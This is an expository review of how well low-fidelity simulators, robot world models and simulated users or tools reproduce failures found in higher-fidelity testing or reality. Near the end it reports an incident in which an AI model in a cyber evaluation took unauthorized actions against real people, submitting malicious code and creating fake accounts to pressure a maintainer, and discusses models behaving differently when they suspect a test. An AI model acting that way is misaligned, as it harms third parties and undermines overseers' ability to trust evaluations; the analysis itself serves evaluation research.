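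The simulators agreed on 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Almost all of this agreement was on passes. Only 1.7% of the scenarios, or about ten, failed in both simulators.

A simulator that reported a pass for every scenario would have agreed with the high-fidelity simulator more often than the low-fidelity simulators did. It would have been wrong about the ten or so scenarios that failed in both low and high fidelity, but right about every scenario that failed only in low fidelity, and there were at least about three times as many of those.

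The rates also depend on how the researchers chose the scenarios. They combined random scenarios with ones from a search for failures to get a balanced set of passes and failures. The agreement rate would probably be higher in ordinary driving, where nearly everything passes in both simulators, but failure recall would not necessarily improve.

### An inconsistency in the published figures

Sorokin and colleagues write that lofi missed hifi failures more often than it reported spurious ones. A footnote in the same paper gives percentages that imply the opposite. For Autoware Mini, it states that 6.5% of lofi failures also failed in hifi, and that lofi caught 11.3% of hifi failures. For every joint failure, there must then have been 1/0.065 − 1 = 14.4 spurious failures and 1/0.113 − 1 = 7.8 missed ones. The footnote's figures for passes give the number of joint passes in the same way:

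| For every joint failure | Autoware Mini | FrenetiX |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious failures | 14.4 | 9.8 |
| Missed failures | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Joint passes | 35.5 | 45.2 |
| Agreement rate that follows | 62% | 78% |
| Agreement rate in the main text | 78.5% | 62.3% |

The footnote implies the same agreement rates as the text, but with the two systems reversed. The systems' names may be swapped, and so may the labels for spurious and missed failures. The contradiction remains unresolved.

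As printed, the footnote puts failure recall at 11.3% for one system and 25.4% for the other. If the labels for spurious and missed failures are swapped, recall was only 6.5% and 9.3%. Either way, low-fidelity simulation caught at most about a quarter of the high-fidelity failures in this sample. That share is rough because it rests on about ten failures that occurred in both simulators.

A swap would make lofi failures somewhat more useful as starting points. The share that recurs in hifi would rise from 6.5% to 11.3% in one case and from 9.3% to 25.4% in the other. Engineers would then have to replay about nine lofi failures to find each hifi failure in the first case, instead of 15, and about four in the second, instead of 11.

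### Choosing a simulator for each scenario

Sorokin and colleagues used the paired runs to build SimFusion, a search that decides which simulator should run each scenario. It works in two phases:

1. Before the search, engineers run a sample of scenarios in both simulators and label each one "agree" or "disagree". They train a classifier to predict the label from the scenario's parameters, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian.
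2. During the search, the classifier estimates the probability that the simulators will agree on each new scenario. If it is above 0.8, the scenario runs in lofi. Otherwise it runs in hifi.

The search is a genetic algorithm that in each generation recombines and slightly alters the most dangerous scenarios found so far. At the end, the researchers rerun every reported low-fidelity failure in the high-fidelity simulator and count only those that recur.

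They compared SimFusion with the same search in lofi alone and in hifi alone, giving each method the same time and repeating each search six times. The averages per search were:

| Scenario | Lofi only | Hifi only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing pedestrian | 17 failures in 663 tests | 76 in 360 | 247 in 410 |
| Car cutting in | 0 in 613 | 129 in 320 | 177 in 305 |
| Lane change | 6 in 273 | 16 in 70 | 44 in 118 |

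On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many high-fidelity failures as a search that used only high-fidelity simulation, and 1.6 times as many as a search guided by a statistical surrogate. It still ran about 62% of its scenarios in the high-fidelity simulators.

The cut-in tests give the clearest evidence against searching only in low-fidelity simulation. Six low-fidelity searches ran 3,675 scenarios in total and produced no failure that recurred in high-fidelity simulation. The high-fidelity searches ran about half as many scenarios, and 40% of those scenarios failed. The counts include only confirmed failures, so they don't show whether the low-fidelity searches found no failures at all or only spurious ones.

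The researchers also grouped similar failures from all the methods, using features such as the car's speed, hardest braking and smallest gap. The lofi search reached 23% of the groups for crossing pedestrians, none for cut-ins and 22% for lane changes. The hifi search reached 60%, 83% and 77%, and SimFusion reached 94%, 100% and 88%. These percentages come closer than failure counts to measuring how many kinds of failure lofi can lead to. But the groups include only failures that at least one method found, so a search that reached 100% of them may still have missed some kinds.

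### How much the classifier contributes

Sorokin and colleagues' figures suggest that most of SimFusion's gain comes from mixing the simulators, although they credit the classifier. SimFusion's advantage over a version that chose simulators at random instead of using the classifier was 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. If the 22% refers to the averages above, random choice found about 36 lane-change failures per search, still more than twice as many as high-fidelity simulation alone.

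It is not clear why mixing lofi and hifi runs helps so much. Lofi runs take less time, so the search gets through more generations. For lane changes, SimFusion completed about 12 generations and the hifi search completed 7. But for crossing pedestrians they completed about 20 and 18, a difference that hardly explains why SimFusion found three times as many failures as the hifi search.

The classifier's test scores raise the same doubt. The best version for crossing pedestrians had an F1 score of 0.87, and the best for lane changes 0.75. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. If "agree" is the positive label, a classifier that always predicted agreement would score 0.88 when the simulators agree on 78.5% of scenarios, and 0.77 when they agree on 62.3%. The trained classifiers may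 still rank scenarios usefully, which is what matters when the search relies only on predictions above 0.8.

The classifier was supposed to keep scenarios out of lofi when lofi would miss their failures. To audit it, the researchers took a sample of scenarios that had passed in lofi during the search and that SimFusion had not run in hifi, and ran them in hifi. In the pedestrian tests 20% of them failed, and in the lane-change tests 16% did, so the classifier evidently kept out only some such scenarios. The paper gives no sample size, so the margin of error is unknown. In the original paired runs, between 6% and 29% of the lofi passes were missed failures, depending on the system and on how one reads the footnote.

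These rates allow a rough estimate of how many failures SimFusion missed. Its six pedestrian searches ran about 1,000 scenarios in lofi. If nearly all of them passed there, about 200 would have failed in hifi. SimFusion reported 1,481 failures, so it would have missed about one in eight of the hifi failures among the scenarios it tried. For lane changes, the same calculation gives about one in five. This is much better than lofi alone, but the estimate doesn't cover failures in scenarios that the search never tried.

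### A small car on a real track

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* compared simulation with reality, using a small robot car with a camera and a LiDAR-type depth sensor. The simulator was fairly detailed, with a 3D copy of the track and a physics engine. It counts as low-fidelity here only because it was compared with a real car.

The researchers tested two driving systems. The *modular* system finds obstacles in the depth data, plans a path around them and follows it. The *end-to-end* system is a neural network, trained on 50 laps of real driving, that turns camera images directly into driving commands. Besides full simulation and real driving, the researchers tried two mixtures. In one, the real car moved but the driving system received simulated sensor data. In the other, they inserted virtual objects into the real sensor data.

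With two obstacles on straight parts of the track, all 40 runs passed, whatever the system and set-up. The verdicts came apart when they placed one obstacle on a bend and another just after it:

| Set-up | Failures, modular system | Failures, end-to-end system |
|---|---|---|
| Real driving | 4 of 8 | 0 of 5 |
| Full simulation | 0 of 8 | 5 of 5 |
| Real car, simulated sensor data | 2 of 8 | 5 of 5 |
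| Real car, virtual objects in real sensor data | 4 of 8 | 0 of 5 |

Simulation missed a failure that the modular system had in half of the real runs. The car hit an obstacle in two of the four failures and left the road in the other two.

To find the cause, the researchers bypassed the modular system's perception and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The car then passed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, and the gap between the real and simulated paths shrank from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. So the failures came from the real system's perception, which detected the obstacles too late, like the car with the half-second delay in the braking example. The problem was hidden in simulation because the simulated data was cleaner.

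This result is more informative than a comparison of sensors or physics alone, because the simulator also had large errors in the car's motion. Given identical steering commands, the real car turned left in a circle with a radius of 1.79 m, and the simulated car in one of about 0.98 m. The wrong verdict disappeared without any change to the simulated steering, presumably because the controller corrects the car's course as it drives. An engineer who ranked the simulator's errors by size might well have started with the steering.

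The end-to-end system, by contrast, avoided the obstacles in every real run and drove off the road in every simulated one, so all the simulated failures were spurious. The network had learned from real images, and the simulated ones looked quite different. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, while real images with virtual obstacles scored 0.93. Using the real car with simulated images removed nearly all the errors in motion but didn't help.

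The simulator overstated the end-to-end system's failures in one room but understated them in a second, which had a different floor and background. In the second room, the system failed all three real runs and passed all three simulated ones. The simulator did not reproduce whatever in the new surroundings made the network fail. Because the error can change direction even for the same system, engineers cannot correct for a simulator with a rule such as "real failures are twice as common".

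The samples are small. If the modular system had the same failure rate in reality and in simulation, all four failures would fall among the real runs about 4% of the time. Eight passes in a row are also weak evidence of a low failure rate, since a system that fails a quarter of its runs would pass eight in a row 10% of the time. The 5-to-0 result for the end-to-end system is harder to attribute to chance. But every run in the table used the same layout of track and obstacles, so the counts show that simulation can give a completely wrong verdict but don't show how often it does. The study warns that its simple tracks, small car and imperfect graphics may have made the gap larger than it would be with an industrial simulator.

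### Disagreement between similar simulators

Some disagreement would remain even if engineers used a more detailed simulator for the first search. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* compared three simulators, BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, without ranking them by fidelity. It tested three lane-keeping neural networks, searching for road shapes that made the car leave its lane.

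The researchers counted a failure as valid if it recurred in all five reruns in every simulator that the search had not used. Of the failures found by searching in a single simulator, 47% were valid. The remaining 53% did not recur consistently in the other two simulators. Flakiness may explain part of this, since a single passing rerun disqualified a failure.

Using two simulators in the search raised the validity rate. An earlier method, *digital siblings*, runs a separate search in each simulator, reruns the resulting tests in the other and keeps the failures that occur in both. It reached 65%. The ensemble method runs every scenario in both simulators during the search and favours those on which they agree. It reached 70%.

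The rates behind these averages vary widely between networks. For two of the networks, 98% or 99% of the failures that BeamNG and Donkey shared also occurred in Udacity, but for the third, only about 26% did. The best pair for the third network was BeamNG and Udacity, at 80%, but the rate for that pair was only 55% for one of the other networks. The researchers suggest that some pairs of simulators expose faults in control and others expose faults in perception. Whatever the reason, a validity rate measured for one driving system may be badly wrong for another, even in the same simulators.

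The ensemble study also trained a classifier to predict disagreement, but used it in the opposite way from SimFusion. If the classifier gave more than a 70% chance of disagreement, the search discarded the scenario without running it. This saves time for engineers who want failures that don't depend on the simulator, but it discards the scenarios most worth running for engineers looking for missed failures.

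### How far the car strays from its plan

Kaufeld and colleagues measured how far a car strayed sideways from its planned path, rather than counting verdicts, and found that it strayed further in sharper bends. They also simulated a touring car, an off-road vehicle and a small city car on a winding road in BeamNG.tech. The shape of the road affected the sideways error more than the choice of vehicle did, although the city car strayed furthest.

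Engineers can use such measurements to decide where to look, but can't convert them into a failure rate, because a car that strays by 30 cm passes on an empty road but may fail beside a parked lorry. Kaufeld and colleagues propose using their software to search directly for scenarios that pass in low fidelity and fail in high fidelity. Their set-up cannot place a moving car in BeamNG.tech, so every run has to start from a standstill, and the backward algorithm would have to replay the whole approach each time.

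### Track tests and a census of bugs

Two older studies are more favourable to simulation. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared tests in simulation with tests of a full-size autonomous car on a track in California. They built a detailed digital copy of the track from laser scans and photographs, and ran the car's complete software in it. In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then walks on. The search varied the pedestrian's starting time, distance walked before stopping and length of hesitation. The researchers then repeated representative cases on the track, with a dummy as the pedestrian.

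Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, so 6.7% were missed failures. These percentages match 5 of 8 and 14 of 15, so the samples were probably small. If those are the actual counts, simulation missed one of the six unsafe results on the track.

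That would be a failure recall of 83%, far above the quarter or less in the paired runs of Sorokin and colleagues. The simulator is a likely reason, since it included the sensors and all of the driving software. But recall also depends on which cases the researchers chose to take to the track. If they had tested ten times as many cases that were safe in simulation, and the same share had turned out unsafe on the track, there would have been ten missed failures instead of one, and recall would have been 33%. The 93.3% figure is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because when nearly all scenarios pass in simulation, missed failures can outnumber caught ones even if only a small share of the passing scenarios are unsafe.

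Fremont and colleagues also ran the same case several times in simulation. The simulated results differed less from each other than from the track results, so variation between simulation runs does not explain the gap on its own.

In *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018) studied whether simulation could have found known bugs in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones, planes and ground vehicles that runs on more than a million machines. From over 29,000 changes to its code, they picked out those that looked like bug fixes. Two team members judged each one independently and a third person settled disagreements, which left 228 fixes.

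Most of the 228 bugs appeared under simple conditions that software simulation could reproduce without special hardware. Ten of them, about 4%, appeared only on specific physical hardware. The researchers had expected most of the bugs to depend on complicated conditions, such as several events at once or particular surroundings.

This is good evidence that a simple simulator can expose many faults in control software, but weaker evidence about how often it misses failures. Timperley and colleagues counted bugs that developers had noticed and fixed, and ArduPilot's developers test every change in simulation, so bugs that show up there may be overrepresented. Reproducing a known bug is also easier than finding it, since many of the bugs required a particular configuration or type of input. Finally, bug counts don't measure how often failures occur, because a single fault in handling sensor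 data could cause more crashes than a hundred faults in rarely used commands.

Sensor faults seem to matter more than a count of bug fixes would suggest. *A study on software bugs in unmanned aircraft systems* examined bug reports for ArduPilot and PX4, another widely used autopilot, and found that mishandled sensor readings were the leading cause of crashes due to bugs. The study also examined such bugs in simulation and found that the projects' records understated how common and how serious they were. A simulator can therefore help find sensor faults too, provided it models sensors and engineers make them fail.

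### A missed failure may have a counterpart nearby

All the comparisons of verdicts run the same scenario in both simulators, so they count a high-fidelity failure as missed even if the low-fidelity simulator fails when the pedestrian steps out half a metre closer. This is equivalent to setting r, the permitted distance between a failure and its counterpart, to zero.

The braking example shows that a failure recall of 8% is compatible with a lofi counterpart for every hifi failure. The lofi car needs 10.5 m to stop and the hifi car needs 16.1 m. Suppose engineers test pedestrians who step out at distances spread evenly from 10 to 25 m ahead. The simulators disagree between 10.5 and 16.1 m, so the agreement rate is 63%. Hifi fails over a range of 6.1 m and lofi over only 0.5 m of it, so failure recall is 8%. Yet every missed failure lies within 5.6 m of a lofi failure, and a search could reach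 it. The agreement rate and recall are close to some of those from Sorokin and colleagues, although their tests had many spurious failures and this example has none.

High recall can also mislead. If a low-fidelity simulator catches 95% of high-fidelity failures and the remaining 5% are skids that it cannot simulate, searching around the low-fidelity failures will find those skids only by luck.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* gives some evidence about where simulators disagree. It maps roads by the sharpness of their bends and the number of turns. The roads on which its classifier predicted disagreement lay between those that passed and those that failed. One would expect this pattern from displaced failures, where two simulators put the boundary between passing and failing in slightly different places. However, these disagreements were predicted,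 not measured, and the classifier used only the shape of the road, so it could not have identified a disagreement that depended on, say, how a simulator draws the lane markings.

The cut-in tests suggest the opposite, since thousands of lofi runs led to no hifi failure, but a hifi search that started from lofi near misses might have found some. A search of nearby scenarios might also have changed the result for the small robot car. Its modular system passed in simulation with the obstacles in their original positions, but nobody tried moving them closer to the bend. If the simulated car had failed with an obstacle 20 cm closer, the real failure would have had a counterpart in simulation. To find out whether failures in the hifi simulator or on the road have lofi counterparts, engineers would have to start from each failure and search similar scenarios in the lofi simulator.

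## Learned simulators and simulated environments for AI agents

An engineer can see from the equations of a kinematic car model that the simulated car cannot skid. Robot developers have begun to test control software in *world models*, which are neural networks that have learned from recorded video how a scene changes when a robot acts. A world model has no such equations to inspect. The same is true when developers of language-model agents use a second language model to simulate the customer or the tools that the agent works with. Both methods reduce the need to test with real robots, people or services, but it is hard to tell in advance which failures they leave out.

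### How a world model replaces the simulator

The robot's control software, called a *policy*, receives camera images and chooses the next movements. The world model takes those images and movements and predicts the next camera images, which go back to the policy. It generates images that are probable given what followed similar images and movements in its training data. Nothing in this loop explicitly calculates mass, friction or contact forces.

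Suppose a world model's training data contains 10,000 attempts to pick up a mug, and in 50 of them the gripper misses because it closes a centimetre too far to one side. A physics simulator can compute this miss from the shapes of the gripper and the mug, even if nobody has ever recorded one. The world model has to learn from the 50 examples that a centimetre's error makes the grasp fail. If it doesn't, it will show a lifted mug about 99.5% of the time, and a policy that always closes a centimetre to one side will pass nearly every simulated test even though it would miss every real mug.

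A video generator can in principle produce any sequence of images, so a failure of this kind is "too rare" rather than impossible. But its probability is low because of how the network was trained, and testing a wider range of scenes may not raise it. Anything the cameras cannot see, such as whether a mug is full, is also an omitted variable.

### Predictions against real robots

The largest comparison with real trials is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), which adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot with four cameras. The study tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box, both in the simulator and on real robots. Including later tests in altered scenes, it used more than 1,600 real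 trials.

The world model ranked the eight policies accurately. Its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones but were consistently lower. The researchers also tested the best policy after changing the background, adding small or large toys as distractions, or asking for an unfamiliar object. Predicted and real success rates under these changes had a correlation of 0.86, and the world model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce success the most.

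The correlation between predicted and real success rates is useful for choosing between policies, but it is weak evidence of how many failures the world model misses. It would be 1 even if the world model halved every success rate. Suppose a policy fails in 30 of 100 scenes in reality and the world model predicts 50 failures. Those 50 could include all 30 real failures or none of them, so failure recall could be anything from 0 to 100%. Calculating it would require the predicted and real outcomes for each scene.

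Choromanski and colleagues report that their simulator handles contact with small objects poorly. In one generated video, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Each run lasts only eight seconds, so failures that take longer to develop cannot occur.

The world model predicted failures that recurred on a real robot. In one generated scene, the policy reached for a red block and touched a person's hand, and in another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The researchers rebuilt such scenes with props, and the robot did the same things. They present these as examples and do not report how many predicted failures did not recur.

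*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even closer match, with a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates across six policies and 540 evaluations. However, this world model received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policy never reacted to a generated image. If the gripper misses a mug and goes back for it, the second attempt is already in the recorded actions. The test therefore measures how well the model predicts the result of given movements, which is easier than predicting what a policy will do when small errors in the generated images affect its next action.

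Other world models err in the opposite direction from DeepMind's. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared generated outcomes with those of a physics simulator for four policies on three two-armed tasks, each in an easy and a hard version. The line through the baseline predictions was

predicted success = 0.919 × reference success + 0.087.

A policy that succeeds 10% of the time in the reference simulator would score about 18%, while one that succeeds 80% would score about 82%. The error is largest for weak policies because the baseline models showed tasks as completed after failed grasps. The paper's training method reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and removed nearly all of the overall bias.

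### Which failures go missing

A policy can have the same success rate in two environments but fail for different reasons in each. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the failures. The researchers ran five policies on 20 tasks in RoboTwin, a physics simulator, and in seven world models, with 50 runs for each policy and task. Experts labelled the stage at which each failure occurred and whether it was a planning error, such as reaching for the wrong object, or an execution error, such as dropping the right one. As a baseline, the researchers repeated the physics simulator runs and compared the two sets of results.

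| Measure | Physics simulator against itself | Seven world models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the policies' success rates | 0.94 | −0.31 to 0.60 |
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 6 points | 16 to 34 points |
| Correlation of how often the policies fail at each stage | 0.90 | −0.12 to 0.10 |

The model with the best success-rate correlation, 0.60, scored only 0.05 on the stages at which runs failed. In one task, a robot had to arrange blocks by size. One policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of the reference runs, but in only 6% of the runs in a world model called DreamDojo, where it failed while placing a block in 46% of runs. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would have worked on how the robot places blocks rather than how it grasps them.

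These correlations are much weaker than DeepMind's, but the world models and the calculations differ. Zhang and colleagues correlated the policies within each task and then averaged the results, so errors on different tasks could not cancel. On a real humanoid robot, the errors in each failure type's frequency were somewhat smaller, at 9 to 24 points, but that test had only two tasks.

The study also looked at the boundary between success and failure. In RoboTwin, the researchers found 60 pairs of neighbouring scenes in which a small change to an object's position, angle or size altered the policy's success rate by at least 30 points. They then measured the change again with fresh runs and tested the same pairs in the world models. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the world model showed a smaller change than the physics simulator. For example, when a bottle was turned from −60 to −80 degrees, one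 policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0% in the physics simulator. Two world models showed a drop of 20 points, one showed no change and four showed an improvement.

The world models ran only the two scenes in each pair, so some of these failures may still occur in them in scenes that were not run. For example, if the policy starts failing at −100 degrees in a world model, runs at −60 and −80 would show no change, even though the failure is 20 degrees away.

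World models can also produce too many failures. In LIBERO, another physics simulator, a policy's success rate at putting away a book fell from 100% to 70% when the book was turned by 10 degrees. In three world models, the success rate was 0% at both angles. The models missed no failures, but because every attempt failed, they could not direct a search to the angle at which success fell in LIBERO.

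### A language model as the customer

A language-model agent, such as one that handles returns for a shop, is hard to test with fixed questions because each reply depends on what the customer said before. τ-bench, a widely used test, has a second language model play the customer. The agent looks up orders and changes them in a database, and an automatic check compares the final state of the database with the correct one.

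*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 people and kept the agent and the 165 tasks the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers, so the most lenient simulation produced about 39% fewer failures than people did.

The simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. They tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might only ask for help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. Failures that start with a vague or impatient message will therefore be rare in such a test, although the simulator could produce them.

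Making a simulated customer sound more human can apparently make it less accurate as a test. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed a model to copy some of the human habits they had measured. Some of the model's habits moved closer to people's, but the error in the agent's success rates grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

The automatic check also matched people's judgments poorly. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed it to be successful, and a third of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The same check was applied to people and simulated customers, so a different definition of failure does not explain the gap between 63.6% and 77.8%, but the check is only a rough measure of customer satisfaction.

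In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 τ-bench tasks with simulated success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, averaging 50%. With American participants, the average was 45.2%, but the success rate was 39% on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%, and 31% on tasks that never succeeded in simulation.

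The second of these gaps is less certain than it looks because the researchers estimated each simulated rate from only five runs. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five about a third of the time, so some tasks in the hardest group were probably easier than their label. Sampling error explains less of the drop from 60% to 39%, because a rate in the middle of the scale is about as likely to be an underestimate as an overestimate.

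The causes of failure differed too. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the human ones. With people, 62% of the failures came from the user, for example through misunderstandings or incomplete answers. Developers who worked only from simulated failures would spend much of their time on the agent's execution and see fewer cases where it should have noticed that the customer was confused.

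The simulation was also less accurate for some customers than for others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a single simulated customer cannot reproduce both groups' results. The average gap between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

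### Emulated tools and live systems

Language models can also simulate tools. ToolEmu, an early system of this kind from 2023, used a language model to write the replies that a bank account or an email program might give, so that researchers could look for dangerous actions without building the real tools or putting them at risk.

Replacing real tools with simulated ones makes little difference for some failures. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined agents that invent results instead of calling a tool. In 320 paired tasks, the rate of invention differed by 2.2 percentage points between simulated and real tools, with a 95% confidence interval of about −6 to +1. The verdicts differed in 33 pairs, but in 23 of these the agent had made a different choice before any tool ran, which suggests ordinary variation between runs. GPT-4.1, one of the four models, showed a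 larger gap of 8.8 points. This type of failure is a favourable case for simulation because an unrealistic reply cannot mislead an agent that never calls a tool.

The content of a tool's replies matters more when the agent has to recover from an error. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. Simulated tools based only on the documentation returned generic error messages. Versions based on the real tools' observed behaviour reproduced the specific error codes, and their replies scored about three times as high on two measures of text similarity to the real ones.

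To make the comparison fair, the researchers copied the starting state of each real interaction into the simulator. This isolates the tools' logic, but it also excludes failures that depend on how that state came about. Suppose an agent fails to close one session in every hundred tasks, and the service allows 50 open sessions. The service will lock the agent out after about 5,000 tasks. A test that resets the service after each task will never reach that limit.

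A closed simulation can also easily leave out side effects on other people. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but AISI had deliberately left the model's internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

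If the test had contained only the simulated network, there would have been no maintainer to deceive. The failure was first found on a live system, and once AISI knew what had happened, its researchers could build the missing part in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model also attacked frequently in simulated replications of the evaluation.

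### When the tested system suspects a test

In the original incident and in the replications, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. Ordinary driving software may react badly to unrealistic images, as the neural network in the small robot car did, but it does not work out what the images are for. A language model may infer the purpose of its inputs from details unrelated to the task, such as an invented company name or an email account with no history. The fidelity of the simulation then affects the model's behaviour, so engineers must consider more than the variables that the task itself depends on.

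A low-fidelity simulation can hide a failure completely. Suppose an agent would misuse a password only if it believed the situation was real. It behaves well in an unconvincing simulation, and may do so in every variation of the scenario, because changing the password or the deadline doesn't make the agent believe the situation is real. A search for the failure then has no near miss to start from.

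The July incident shows the reverse, a failure that may depend on the model believing that the situation is unreal. Such a failure appears readily in simulation. Testers may dismiss it as spurious because the model was right that it was in a simulation, but the same reasoning led Mythos 5 to act against real people. The replications also included cases where the model attacked even though it said, when asked directly, that this would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

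Thoughts about being tested are now very common in evaluations. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model was not necessarily convinced each time, and the thought may not have changed what it did. The figure also does not show how often the model has the same thought in ordinary use. If that rate is also near 96%, the tests are representative in this respect, but if it is 5%, the tests hardly covered how the model behaves without the thought, as it does in most ordinary use.

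In the worst case, the model misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test. Suppose it passes all 300 runs of an evaluation. For a system that cannot suspect a test, 300 passes would rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. But this model would be free of suspicion in only about 12 of the runs, and 12 passes rule out only failure rates above about 22% at the same confidence level.

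Anthropic has published a measurement that is closer to behavior. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states to check whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The essay objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Awareness of a test could have led the model to hold back from an attack, or to take a risk because nothing seemed to be at stake.

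XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the models that followed Mythos 5 behaved better in tests of this kind, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. An improvement from training could well carry over to ordinary use, but one that depends on recognizing a test might not. The test results alone would look the same in either case.

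## What evidence would show that transfer is adequate

Engineers usually justify relying on a simulator by comparing it with a better simulator or with reality. They report how often the verdicts agree, how similar the car's path or the camera images are, or how well average scores correlate. All of these measures can look excellent even when the simulator misses most failures.

### Good scores for a simulator that misses failures

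Suppose engineers run 1,000 scenarios in both a lofi and a hifi simulator:

| | Passes in hifi | Fails in hifi | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passes in lofi** | 980 | 18 | 998 |
| **Fails in lofi** | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The agreement rate is 98.2% (982 of 1,000), but failure recall is only 10% (2 of 20). A simulator that reported a pass every time would have an agreement rate of 98.0%.

Here, a low-fidelity pass is only weak evidence that a scenario will pass in high fidelity. It lowers the chance of a high-fidelity failure from 2.0% to 1.8% (18 in 998).

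*Cohen's kappa*, a standard statistic that corrects agreement for chance, shows the problem better. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and here it is 0.18. But kappa does not distinguish missed failures from spurious ones. Swapping the two simulators in the table would leave kappa at 0.18 but raise failure recall to 100%.

Average differences between trajectories hide missed failures in a similar way. Suppose the car's positions in the two simulators differ by 0.1 m in the 982 scenarios with matching verdicts and by 5 m in the other 18. The average difference is only 0.19 m, which looks good. A small difference can also change a verdict. If the car must stay at least 1 m from the pedestrian, a 10 cm difference is enough to turn a success at 1.05 m in lofi into a failure at 0.95 m in hifi.

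Image similarity depends mostly on the background. In a camera image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with a 60-degree field of view, a pedestrian 60 m away covers about 650 pixels, or 0.03% of the image. A simulator could leave the pedestrian out and still match 99.97% of the pixels. Slightly darkening the image, however, changes every pixel but may not affect detection. Lambertenghi and colleagues mark four visible differences between a real camera image and a simulated one, including the road markings and the shape of a vehicle, and note that the effect of these differences on test verdicts needs separate investigation.

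Average scores from a low-fidelity and a high-fidelity simulator can correlate perfectly even if the low-fidelity simulator misses an entire type of failure. Suppose five versions of the driving software hit pedestrians in 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of scenarios, and each version also skids in another 1%. A low-fidelity simulator that reproduces every pedestrian collision but no skids gives failure rates of 1% to 5%, while the high-fidelity rates are 2% to 6%. The correlation between the two sets of rates is exactly 1.

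### Starting from the high-fidelity failures

Ordinary runs, in which nothing goes wrong, dominate most of these measures. A more direct test starts from hifi failures and looks for their lofi counterparts:

1. Decide in advance which scenarios to sample and how often each occurs, what counts as a failure, how to measure the distance between scenarios, how close a counterpart has to be (r), and how many runs each search may use.
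2. Collect hifi failures without using lofi at any point, either to choose scenarios or to decide when to stop.
3. Rerun each failure several times to find out how consistently it occurs, and sort the failures by mechanism, such as late detection or skidding, before anyone sees the lofi results.
4. For each hifi failure, search the lofi scenarios within r of it for one that fails.
5. Start a hifi search from that lofi failure, and check whether it reaches the original failure or one with the same cause.
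6. Report the share of hifi failures for which step 4 or step 5 was unsuccessful, both overall and for each mechanism.

Engineers have to make the choices in step 1 before they see the results, because otherwise they can get almost any answer. In the braking example, raising r from 3 m to 6 m gives every missed failure a counterpart.

A large r also requires a control. Suppose 90% of hifi failures have a lofi failure within r, but 85% of randomly chosen hifi passes do too. Lofi failures are then near most scenarios, so engineers can learn little from them about where the hifi car fails. Engineers can check for this by running steps 4 and 5 from a sample of hifi passes.

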